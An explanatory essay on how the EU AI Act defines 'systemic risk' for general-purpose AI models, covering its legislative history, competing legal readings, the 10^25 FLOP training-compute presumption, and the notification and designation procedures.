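# How the EU AI Act turns "systemic risk" into duties for general-purpose AI models

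## What is the AI Act, and how did systemic risk enter it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Under Article 1, the Act aims to improve the single market and increase the uptake of AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the current text, shows that the Act excludes some uses, such as AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

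Most of the Act deals with products and what people use them for. Chapter V instead regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many different products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Chapter V also contains the Act's category of "systemic risk". The first draft of the law had neither the chapter nor the category.

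### The design of 2021

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. It modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, which requires manufacturers of products such as lifts and toys to show that they are safe before selling them. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, likens the provider of an AI system to such a manufacturer. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

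How much a provider has to do depends on the use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, set out four tiers:

- Prohibited practices, such as social scoring, or building a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet.
- High-risk systems, which take up most of the Act's substantive provisions. Some count as high-risk because of what they do (recruitment, credit scoring), others because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.
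- Systems with transparency duties. A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, and whoever publishes a deep fake has to label it.
- Everything else, with no specific duties.

According to Kutterer, the Commission's impact assessment estimated that the second tier, high-risk applications, would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all applications.

The Act classifies AI systems by their "intended purpose", which it defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A program that sorts customer emails carries almost no duties, but much the same program becomes a high-risk system if the provider sells it to sort job applications.

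Under this draft, a company that supplied a trained model for someone else's product had very few duties. A recital said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies using them. Kutterer explains that this looked reasonable in 2021 because the Commission had in mind models trained for one job, such as classifying images, and assumed that the maker of a high-risk product would get whatever information it needed from its suppliers.

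### General-purpose models and the negotiations

A large language model has no single intended purpose in this sense. The same model can draft wedding speeches, write malware and rank job applicants, and its developer may never learn which of these a given customer wants. Gstrein and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to place in any tier, since tiers are based on purpose. There was also a worry that every product built on a model would inherit its flaws, and that the companies making those products might be unable to find or fix them.

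The presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, passes to another country every six months. Kutterer traces how three successive presidencies treated general-purpose AI differently. In November 2021, Slovenia explicitly left it out. In June 2022, France added a new title that extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems if somebody used them in high-risk settings. The Czech presidency kept that extension but left the details to later Commission rules, which let governments avoid an open dispute over them. The Council adopted its negotiating position on that basis on 6 December 2022. The duties still depended on high-risk use, which left a large loophole because a model's provider could avoid them by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of use.

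OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position, and by January 2023 the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so it could revise its draft to take ChatGPT into account. The text it adopted on 14 June 2023 put duties directly on developers of "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined in 2021 for large models that others adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to design and test these models with risks in mind, however they were later used.

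That led to the dispute of autumn 2023, when Parliament, Council and Commission met to agree a single text. By Kutterer's account, whether to regulate model developers at all was among the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted Parliament's approach. The final session lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues, and ended in a political deal on 8 December.

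The compromise was a separate chapter with two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act identifies these models by capability, and in practice mostly by how much computation was used to train them. Kutterer traces much of the chapter's substance to Parliament, its structure to the Council, and other elements to the EU's recent laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

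In January 2024, working from a leaked draft, she saw a difficulty in how the text joined "systemic", which describes how a harm spreads, with "highly capable", which describes a model. She thought the text needed to be clearer about what made a risk systemic.

The remaining steps were formal. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to European Sources Online, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July.

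### From the model to the recruitment tool

The two-part structure only works if one can tell a model from a system, but the Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model" itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and over 80 regulatory and technical documents and found that they don't distinguish the two terms consistently. It proposes a workable distinction. The model is the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, together with the architecture that arranges them. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output.

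A developer might train a large language model and sell access to it. A software firm buys access and uses the model to build a recruitment tool. The firm writes instructions for how the model should score a CV, connects a database of applications, adds a screen that shows the scores, and sells the tool under its own brand. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview.

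The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, so Chapter V applies to it. The software firm is a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on a model. It is also the provider of a high-risk AI system, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The supermarket chain is a deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system in a professional capacity. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to polish a CV is not a deployer and has no duties. The Act calls the applicants "affected persons". One company can hold several of these roles. If the developer also built and sold the recruitment tool, it would be both model provider and downstream provider.

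Whether a fault lies in the model or in the system built on it matters a good deal, because it can determine who is responsible. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that components added at the system level had drawn out the obscene material. The same question would arise if the recruitment tool rejected older applicants. The bias could come from the model's training, the software firm's scoring instructions, or both together.

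*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) describes Chapter V as a parallel regime that lawmakers added to a framework built around systems. As a result, the Act distributes its duties along a chain of three links, from model provider to system provider to deployer. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche doubt that real supply chains look like this at all. Actual products often combine several models, some of them trained on the output of others, and customers may get them through a cloud platform, which the Act barely mentions. The paper was written for a Brussels think tank, with support from its members Amazon and Microsoft. That funding is a reason for some care with the paper's recommendations, but its description of the market seems hard to dispute.

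### Who supervises, and what binds

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not an independent agency, and every reference to it in the text counts as a reference to the Commission. National authorities have no enforcement power of their own over these models.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. It helps develop methods for evaluating models and can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission may then designate that model as posing systemic risk.

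National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety in each member state, supervise most AI systems. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation from July 2026, redrew the exceptions. Under it, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company, or another in its group, made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Some systems are carved out, including AI in regulated products and AI for the courts. In the recruitment example, the independent software firm deals with a national authority. If the model's developer had made the tool, it would deal with the AI Office for both the model and the tool. The supermarket chain deals with its national authority in either case.

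Three kinds of text govern what a model provider has to do, and they differ in legal force. The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without a national law to put it into effect. The Commission's guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act. They are not law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union may read the Act differently, but companies have reason to take them seriously because the Commission is their supervisor.

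The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter turns the broad duties for systemic-risk models into specific steps. Providers that sign may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, under which authorities take compliance as given. That requires a European harmonised standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request. The Omnibus recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

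The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the Code and give it general validity across the EU. Article 55 still refers to providers who do not follow an "approved" code, but the recitals indicate that a finding of adequacy by the Commission is enough. If the Commission judges the Code inadequate, it can still issue binding common rules instead.

### The timetable

The Act's rules apply in stages, and the Omnibus changed some of the dates. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both, saying that the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the delay includes AI used in employment.

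| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; the AI Office can enforce the model duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
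| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products |

The rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added last, therefore took effect well before the high-risk rules around which the Commission had designed the Act. In the recruitment example, the model developer already has duties under Chapter V, but the software firm and the supermarket chain will not have high-risk duties until December 2027.

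If several hundred employers use tools built on that one model, and each tool rejects a certain kind of applicant slightly too often, no employer would see much wrong in its own figures, but the effect across the labour market could be large. The Act's definition of systemic risk seems broad enough to cover this, since it includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on "the society as a whole". But the Act classifies models one at a time and places the duties on each model's provider. This leaves open whether a provider can find and prevent a harm to society by examining its own model.

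## What does the Act mean by "systemic risk"?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single long sentence. The wording is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of an online edition of the Act, and it contains four conditions. A systemic risk is a risk that:

- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models;
- has "a significant impact on the Union market";
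- has that impact either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on fundamental rights, health, safety, public security or "the society as a whole";
- can spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The definition of systemic risk relies on two others. High-impact capabilities are those at or above the level of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Risk, under Article 3(2), is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A small chance of a catastrophe can therefore be a large risk, and so can near-certain, modest harm to a great many people.

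The role of "reach" in the definition is unclear. In Article 3(65), reach is one of two ways for a risk to affect the market, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the internal market. Yet the same sentence starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so it does not clearly settle whether reach alone is enough. A question-and-answer text from the European Commission also covers both the most advanced models and "other models that have an equivalent impact".

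For examples one has to turn to Recital 110. Recitals explain an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties. The list on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page starts with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. It continues with effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and with the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A further passage adds:

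- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive hacking;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- a chain reaction from one event that could affect a whole city or community.

The list therefore includes both a biased CV screener and help with a nerve agent. Some items on it may not meet the four conditions in Article 3(65).

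### How finance uses the term

The term comes from finance, where its meaning is fairly settled. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott define systemic risk as the risk that a whole system breaks down, and not just some of its parts. Theirs is one of the most cited definitions, according to Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, quotes the rest of their sentence, which adds that the evidence of systemic risk is most or all of the parts moving together. Steven Schwarcz, writing around the 2008 financial crisis, emphasised the mechanism, in which one event sets off a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

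EU law already had a similar definition. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

In all three definitions, the danger lies in how the parts of a system connect. If one bank cannot pay a second, the second may be unable to pay a third, and frightened depositors may then withdraw their money from a fourth that was sound. An inspector who examined each bank separately could miss this risk.

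The AI Act's definition locates the risk in the capabilities of a component, the model, and has no equivalent of the banking system. The phrase about spreading across the value chain comes closest to contagion, but it also covers a simpler process, in which hundreds of products inherit the same flaw from one model without affecting each other. Only the chain reaction in Recital 110 closely resembles a bank run. Hacker and colleagues argue that a definition built on the advanced capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on systemic risk, which focused on interactions.

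Carey, by contrast, objects that the Act has made the concept of systemic risk much wider. Financial systemic risk arises inside the financial system, he writes, whereas much of the risk from general-purpose AI arises where a model interacts with society, for example in elections or in existing inequalities. The two criticisms are compatible, because the Act covers a broad range of harms but only from a narrow range of sources.

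### Three readings of "specific"

Language models of every size produce biased text and false statements, and even fairly old ones can help somebody write a phishing email, so it is unclear what makes a risk "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues set out three readings.

If the Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a category of risk, the term covers only categories that are unique to the most advanced models. Hardly any would qualify, since older models also give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation or bioterrorism.

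On a risk-level reading, the type of risk need not be new, but the most advanced models must make it significantly larger. If an older model gives a would-be weapon maker a little help and a frontier model gives a lot, the risk is specific to the frontier model. A risk that is the same in both models doesn't count, however high it is.

On a shared-capability reading, the risk only has to come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if many other models have it too. This reading would cover the bias and falsehoods that come with writing text and generating images.

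Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but conclude that the risk-level reading prevails. They are surely right to reject the risk-category reading. That reading would exclude help with weapons and hacking, which Recital 110 names as examples of systemic risk, and leave the duties with almost nothing to apply to.

The choice between the risk-level and shared-capability readings is closer. Article 3(2) supports the risk-level reading by making risk a matter of degree, as does Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. Hacker and colleagues add three arguments against the shared-capability reading. First, the Code of Practice describes the relevant capabilities narrowly. Second, the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities do not include generic ones. Third, Article 51, on classification, links high-impact capabilities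 to benchmarks and training compute, which would be strange if ordinary text generation were enough.

The Code and the guidelines are weak evidence because neither binds the Court of Justice. Article 51 is much stronger evidence because it is part of the Act. In addition, the word "specific" would add almost nothing to the definition if a capability common to every chatbot satisfied it.

Still, the Act's text gives the shared-capability reading some support. High-impact capabilities only have to "match" those of the most advanced models, and a cheap model may well match the best one at writing a rejection letter. Recital 110 also lists bias and false content without requiring that they be worse in newer models. A court that gave great weight to the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights could adopt this reading, though it would have to interpret the word "specific" very loosely.

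The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter, independent experts whom the European Commission appointed, took the narrower view. In a statement included with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also asked the Commission to announce, as an enforcement priority, that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier, which suggests that not everyone already agreed.

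Academic guidance on the Act is still incomplete. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The commentary launched with Chapter V, but the Act defines systemic risk in Chapter I.

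Under either reading, the comparison with the "most advanced" models creates what Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem". Suppose that thousands of companies use a model that was among the best in the world when it came out, and that a year later competitors have overtaken it. The model and its uses haven't changed, and the danger is no smaller, but the model's capabilities may no longer match the frontier. If progress stalls instead, and dozens of models catch up with each other, it becomes unclear which of them are the "most advanced".

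Hacker and colleagues also give examples of serious harm from models that were never at the frontier. One is "nudification", in which fairly ordinary image models turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material. Lawmakers can therefore act against a widespread harm without calling it systemic, but in this case they had to know about the harm first.

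### Two readings of "Union market"

The definition oddly requires a significant impact on the Union market, even though it also covers fundamental rights and society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow reading and a broad one.

On the narrow reading, the impact has to be economic. This fits the Act's roots in product-safety law and one of its legal bases, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market. Discrimination by AI would then matter only to the extent that it distorted hiring, lending or some other market, and falsehoods about a candidate for office might not matter.

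Hacker and colleagues prefer the broad reading, on which the Union market includes the legal order that makes it possible, and fundamental rights are part of that order. They cite the economic historian Karl Polanyi, among others, for the idea that laws and institutions create markets. They also argue from the Act's text, which refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, and from its list of high-risk uses, which goes well beyond commerce. They admit that the wording is not conclusive. It still requires an impact on the market as well as an effect on rights.

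The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also rests on Article 114, but its provisions on systemic risk contain no market condition. So the legal basis does not require the narrow reading. On the other hand, lawmakers evidently knew they could omit a market condition, yet they included one in the AI Act.

Recital 110 is better evidence for the broad reading. It lists negative effects on democratic processes separately from effects on economic security, and it would be odd if election interference counted only when it cost businesses money. The broad reading therefore seems more convincing, although under it the words "Union market" add little beyond requiring that the effects occur in the EU.

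### Discrimination and false answers

The recruitment tools from the previous section, all built on one model and all slightly biased in the same way, make a good test.

Three of the four conditions are fairly easy to meet. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right under the EU Charter, so the flaw has a negative effect of the required kind. It spreads from the model into hundreds of products. It also affects the market, even on the narrow reading, because biased hiring stops employers from finding the best candidates, as Hacker and colleagues note. Biased credit scoring likewise keeps some groups from getting loans.

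Specificity is the problem. On the risk-level reading, one would have to show that the most advanced models make discrimination significantly worse, and the research that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed:

- Work by Anthropic found that larger models trained with human or AI feedback can show less of certain explicit biases.
- A well-known 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" suggested that scale often amplifies bias, because more training data brings in more of society's existing prejudices.
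- A large comparison from 2024 found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context, and that larger models are not reliably fairer.
- Other research found that implicit bias, such as associating certain groups with certain jobs, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT model families.

These studies mostly concern models several generations old, so they provide little evidence about the size of the problem today. Even if they were current, they would not show the clear increase that the risk-level reading requires.

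Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. They argue that companies use the most advanced models for more purposes and that people trust them more, so the same amount of bias does more damage. This is plausible, but the argument depends more on a model's reach than on its capabilities. If a model is popular because it is capable, its reach arguably does result from its capabilities. But a model may also be popular because it is cheap or comes free with office software, and then the harm could be just as large without being specific to any advanced capability.

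The second test concerns hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements that a model presents as fact. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. Although this was terrible for him, they doubt that such a case is systemic if it remains exceptional. The systemic risk they have in mind is that false statements become so common that people lose trust in their sources of information, including the evidence that courts use.

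At that scale, hallucinations also spread through the value chain into every product built on the model. The market condition is harder to meet than for discrimination because damage to reputations or public debate is hard to express in economic terms, so the choice between the narrow and broad readings matters here. But specificity is again the main obstacle, because hallucinations tend to become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are old, but the legal argument depends on the direction of the change. If R(new) is smaller than R(old), the difference is negative and the risk fails the specificity condition.

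Hacker and colleagues see one narrow way around this. A better model may state its falsehoods more convincingly, with sources that look real, so people may be more likely to act on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older model gives 100 false answers in every 1,000 and users act on one false answer in 50, which makes two harmful results. A newer model gives only 30 false answers in every 1,000, but users trust it more and act on one in ten, which makes three. The risk has gone up by half even though the model is far more accurate. If users act on one in 20 instead, there are 1.5 harmful results, so the risk has gone down and no longer fits the definition.

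So the risk depends on how people behave, which varies with the product and the setting. If the risk does go down, the older model poses the larger risk, but only the newer one is among the most advanced. Hallucinations would then not be a systemic risk of either model, even if both were misleading millions of people.

Hacker and colleagues treat discrimination as a systemic risk but see only "a narrow road" for hallucinations to qualify, which seems inconsistent. If wider use and greater trust make discrimination specific to the most advanced models, they should do the same for hallucinations. Recital 110 mentions discriminatory and false content together.

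Their third example, environmental damage, qualifies more easily as a systemic risk under the Act, in their view, because larger models generally use more energy and water. That conclusion is open to doubt, since the definition refers to a model's capabilities and the damage comes from the computation needed to train and run it. The example still illustrates that, under the risk-level reading, a fairly small harm that grows with each generation of models is more likely to count than a very large one that slowly shrinks.

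### Who gets to decide?

Carey argues that the wording is loose because lawmakers used "systemic risk" to stand in for what they did not know. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and lawmakers needed a category even though nobody could say with confidence what harms would follow. The definition is partly circular because it measures high-impact capabilities against whatever the best models can do at the time, so a company cannot work out in advance what will count. In Carey's view, the Act makes this uncertainty a permanent part of the law.

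Carey borrows a comparison from EU fisheries law. Lawmakers set rules on the mesh size of fishing nets based on the scientific view that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned this view, because removing the large fish left behind a poorer genetic stock. With general-purpose AI, he argues, the science on possible harms was unsettled to begin with.

Carey thinks that much of the decision about which risks count falls to the providers, through their own risk assessments and their part in drafting the Code. He expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure. As evidence he cites a draft of the Code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the required list to one for "potential consideration". The final Code also leaves fundamental rights off its list of specified risks as a category of their own. But independent experts chaired the drafting, and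 over a thousand parties took part, including academics and civil society groups, so the providers did not write the rules alone. Carey's point is stronger for the assessments, which each provider carries out on its own model.

Vague wording may also help providers in disputes. The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who thinks the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" make it easy to confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects. He asks whether providers will exploit this confusion. A provider might, for example, accept that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic.

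*Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) raises a constitutional objection. The EU treaties reserve political choices to the legislature. *Meroni* (1958) concerned powers that a European authority had handed to private bodies. The Court of Justice allowed the delegation of clearly defined executive powers, which judges can check against objective criteria, but not of wide discretion to balance competing aims. In a later case about border guards at sea, the Court held that the legislature itself had to decide on rules allowing serious interference with fundamental rights.

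Palumbo argues that managing systemic risk involves this kind of discretion. There is no objective measure of harm to society. People disagree about what a healthy public debate looks like and how much false speech a democracy should tolerate. A company that has to reduce such risks under the Commission's supervision ends up answering these questions, and its answers may restrict other people's freedom of expression.

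The objection is strongest for online platforms, which can remove or hide lawful posts. When a model refuses to write something, users can still write it themselves, so the interference seems milder. An open-ended duty also does not automatically transfer political power. In media law and platform regulation, the Court has accepted that legislators may need broad terms to keep up with changing circumstances, and that companies may need room to choose how to comply.

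The best argument for a flexible definition is probably what happened to the 2021 draft. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and ChatGPT disrupted that scheme within two years. A closed list of systemic risks could have become outdated just as quickly. Even in finance, where regulators have clearer mandates and more developed indicators, scholars have described systemic risk as something one recognises on sight.

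This argument supports the open-ended list of harms in Article 3(65). It gives much less support to the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which limits the definition. If a cheap, popular and technically unremarkable model caused an unforeseen harm, the broad words about fundamental rights and society would cover the harm, but the word "specific" would probably exclude the risk.

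## Which models are presumed to pose systemic risk?

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) needs a good deal of interpretation. Article 51, which decides which models carry the extra duties, is much more mechanical. A general-purpose AI model becomes a systemic-risk model in either of two ways:

- it has high-impact capabilities;
- the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

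Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. An earlier version of the Commission's *General FAQ* put the cost of a training run of this size at tens of millions of euros, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

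If a model is above this threshold, it is up to the provider to argue that it does not belong in the systemic-risk category. Nobody has to show that the model can help build a weapon, or that it meets the four conditions in Article 3(65).

### Two models and a formula

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the design of the model. For a dense language model, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the approximation is:

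compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four.

A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, comes out at:

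6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold, so the presumption applies. The Austrian regulator RTR has the same figure for the Llama model, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

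That is less than two thirds of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

Neither calculation includes the number of users. The first model would still be above the threshold if only a few hundred researchers ever used it. Even if the second model had 100 million daily users and every recruitment tool in Europe ran on it, its training compute would still be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If hundreds of employers' hiring tools share a slight bias, the harm depends largely on the number of employers, but that number doesn't affect the presumption. According to Recital 111, thresholds could take account of how many users a model may affect, but the present one doesn't.

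The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The guidelines give a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and assume that training achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

Many recent models, including DeepSeek's, use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. Putting all the parameters into the formula therefore overstates the training computation. Suppose that such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. With all 600 billion parameters, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. The actual computation is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below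 it. The lower figure is the right one because the threshold in Article 51 is based on computation, not size. The guidelines offer the formula only for some dense models.

### What goes into the total

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. The guidelines' general rule is that providers should count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes:

- all training that changes the model's parameters, which covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the initial run on large amounts of data;
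- generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the provider throws away. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count;
- the training of any other models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one or uses as its starting point.

Providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- tests, such as model evaluations;
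- research that improves the model only because the staff learn from it, including failed experiments;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

Further training by the same provider counts toward the total, even after release, because the European Commission treats it as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. A different company that modified the model would normally become a provider only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

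Providers can choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't change the result in either of the two worked cases. It could change the result for a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### Telling the Commission, and arguing back

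Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before they train a large model, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, they have to keep monitoring the compute. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

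The provider can argue with its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. It can argue this in two ways, one of which is much more likely to be accepted under the guidelines.

A provider can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, for instance with benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability, and considers how far it is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models only slightly above the threshold should therefore find this argument easier to make as the most advanced models improve.

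Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risks. The guidelines rule out the most obvious argument, that the provider has made the model safe. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent is still a systemic-risk model even if it has learnt to refuse. The safeguards count later, towards the provider's duty to mitigate the risk. This seems right, since otherwise a provider could avoid supervision of its safeguards just by claiming that they work.

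The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

One gap in Article 52 concerns models that fall behind as the frontier moves. The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification", but doesn't expressly let it try again later. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII, by contrast, can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Perhaps a provider could argue that an overtaken model no longer "has" high-impact capabilities and so automatically falls outside Article 51, but the procedure doesn't mention this.

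The other gap concerns models that have high-impact capabilities but were trained with little compute. Article 51 classifies them as posing systemic risk, but according to the guidelines, only compute thresholds currently trigger the duty to notify. The provider of such a model could therefore have no duty to notify the Commission, which would have to identify the model itself.

### Designation and the test of reach

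If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model under Annex XIII, and those duties begin when it informs the provider.

The Commission can use Annex XIII on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel is in place, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair. Annex XIII lists seven criteria:

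- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- (c) the amount of training compute, or other signs of it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- (d) what kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
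- (f) whether it has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Under criterion (f), the Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The presumption based on 10,000 business users is much weaker than the automatic threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A provider that gains its 10,000th business user doesn't have to notify the Commission and acquires no new duties. The presumption settles only one of seven criteria, and the Commission "may" then designate the model based on an overall assessment. If 12,000 companies registered to use the 70-billion-parameter model, it still wouldn't be a systemic-risk model unless the Commission designated it.

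Counting only "registered" users may also understate the reach of a model that anyone can download for free. Companies can run such a model on their own computers without registering, so it could spread through thousands of businesses and have very few registered users.

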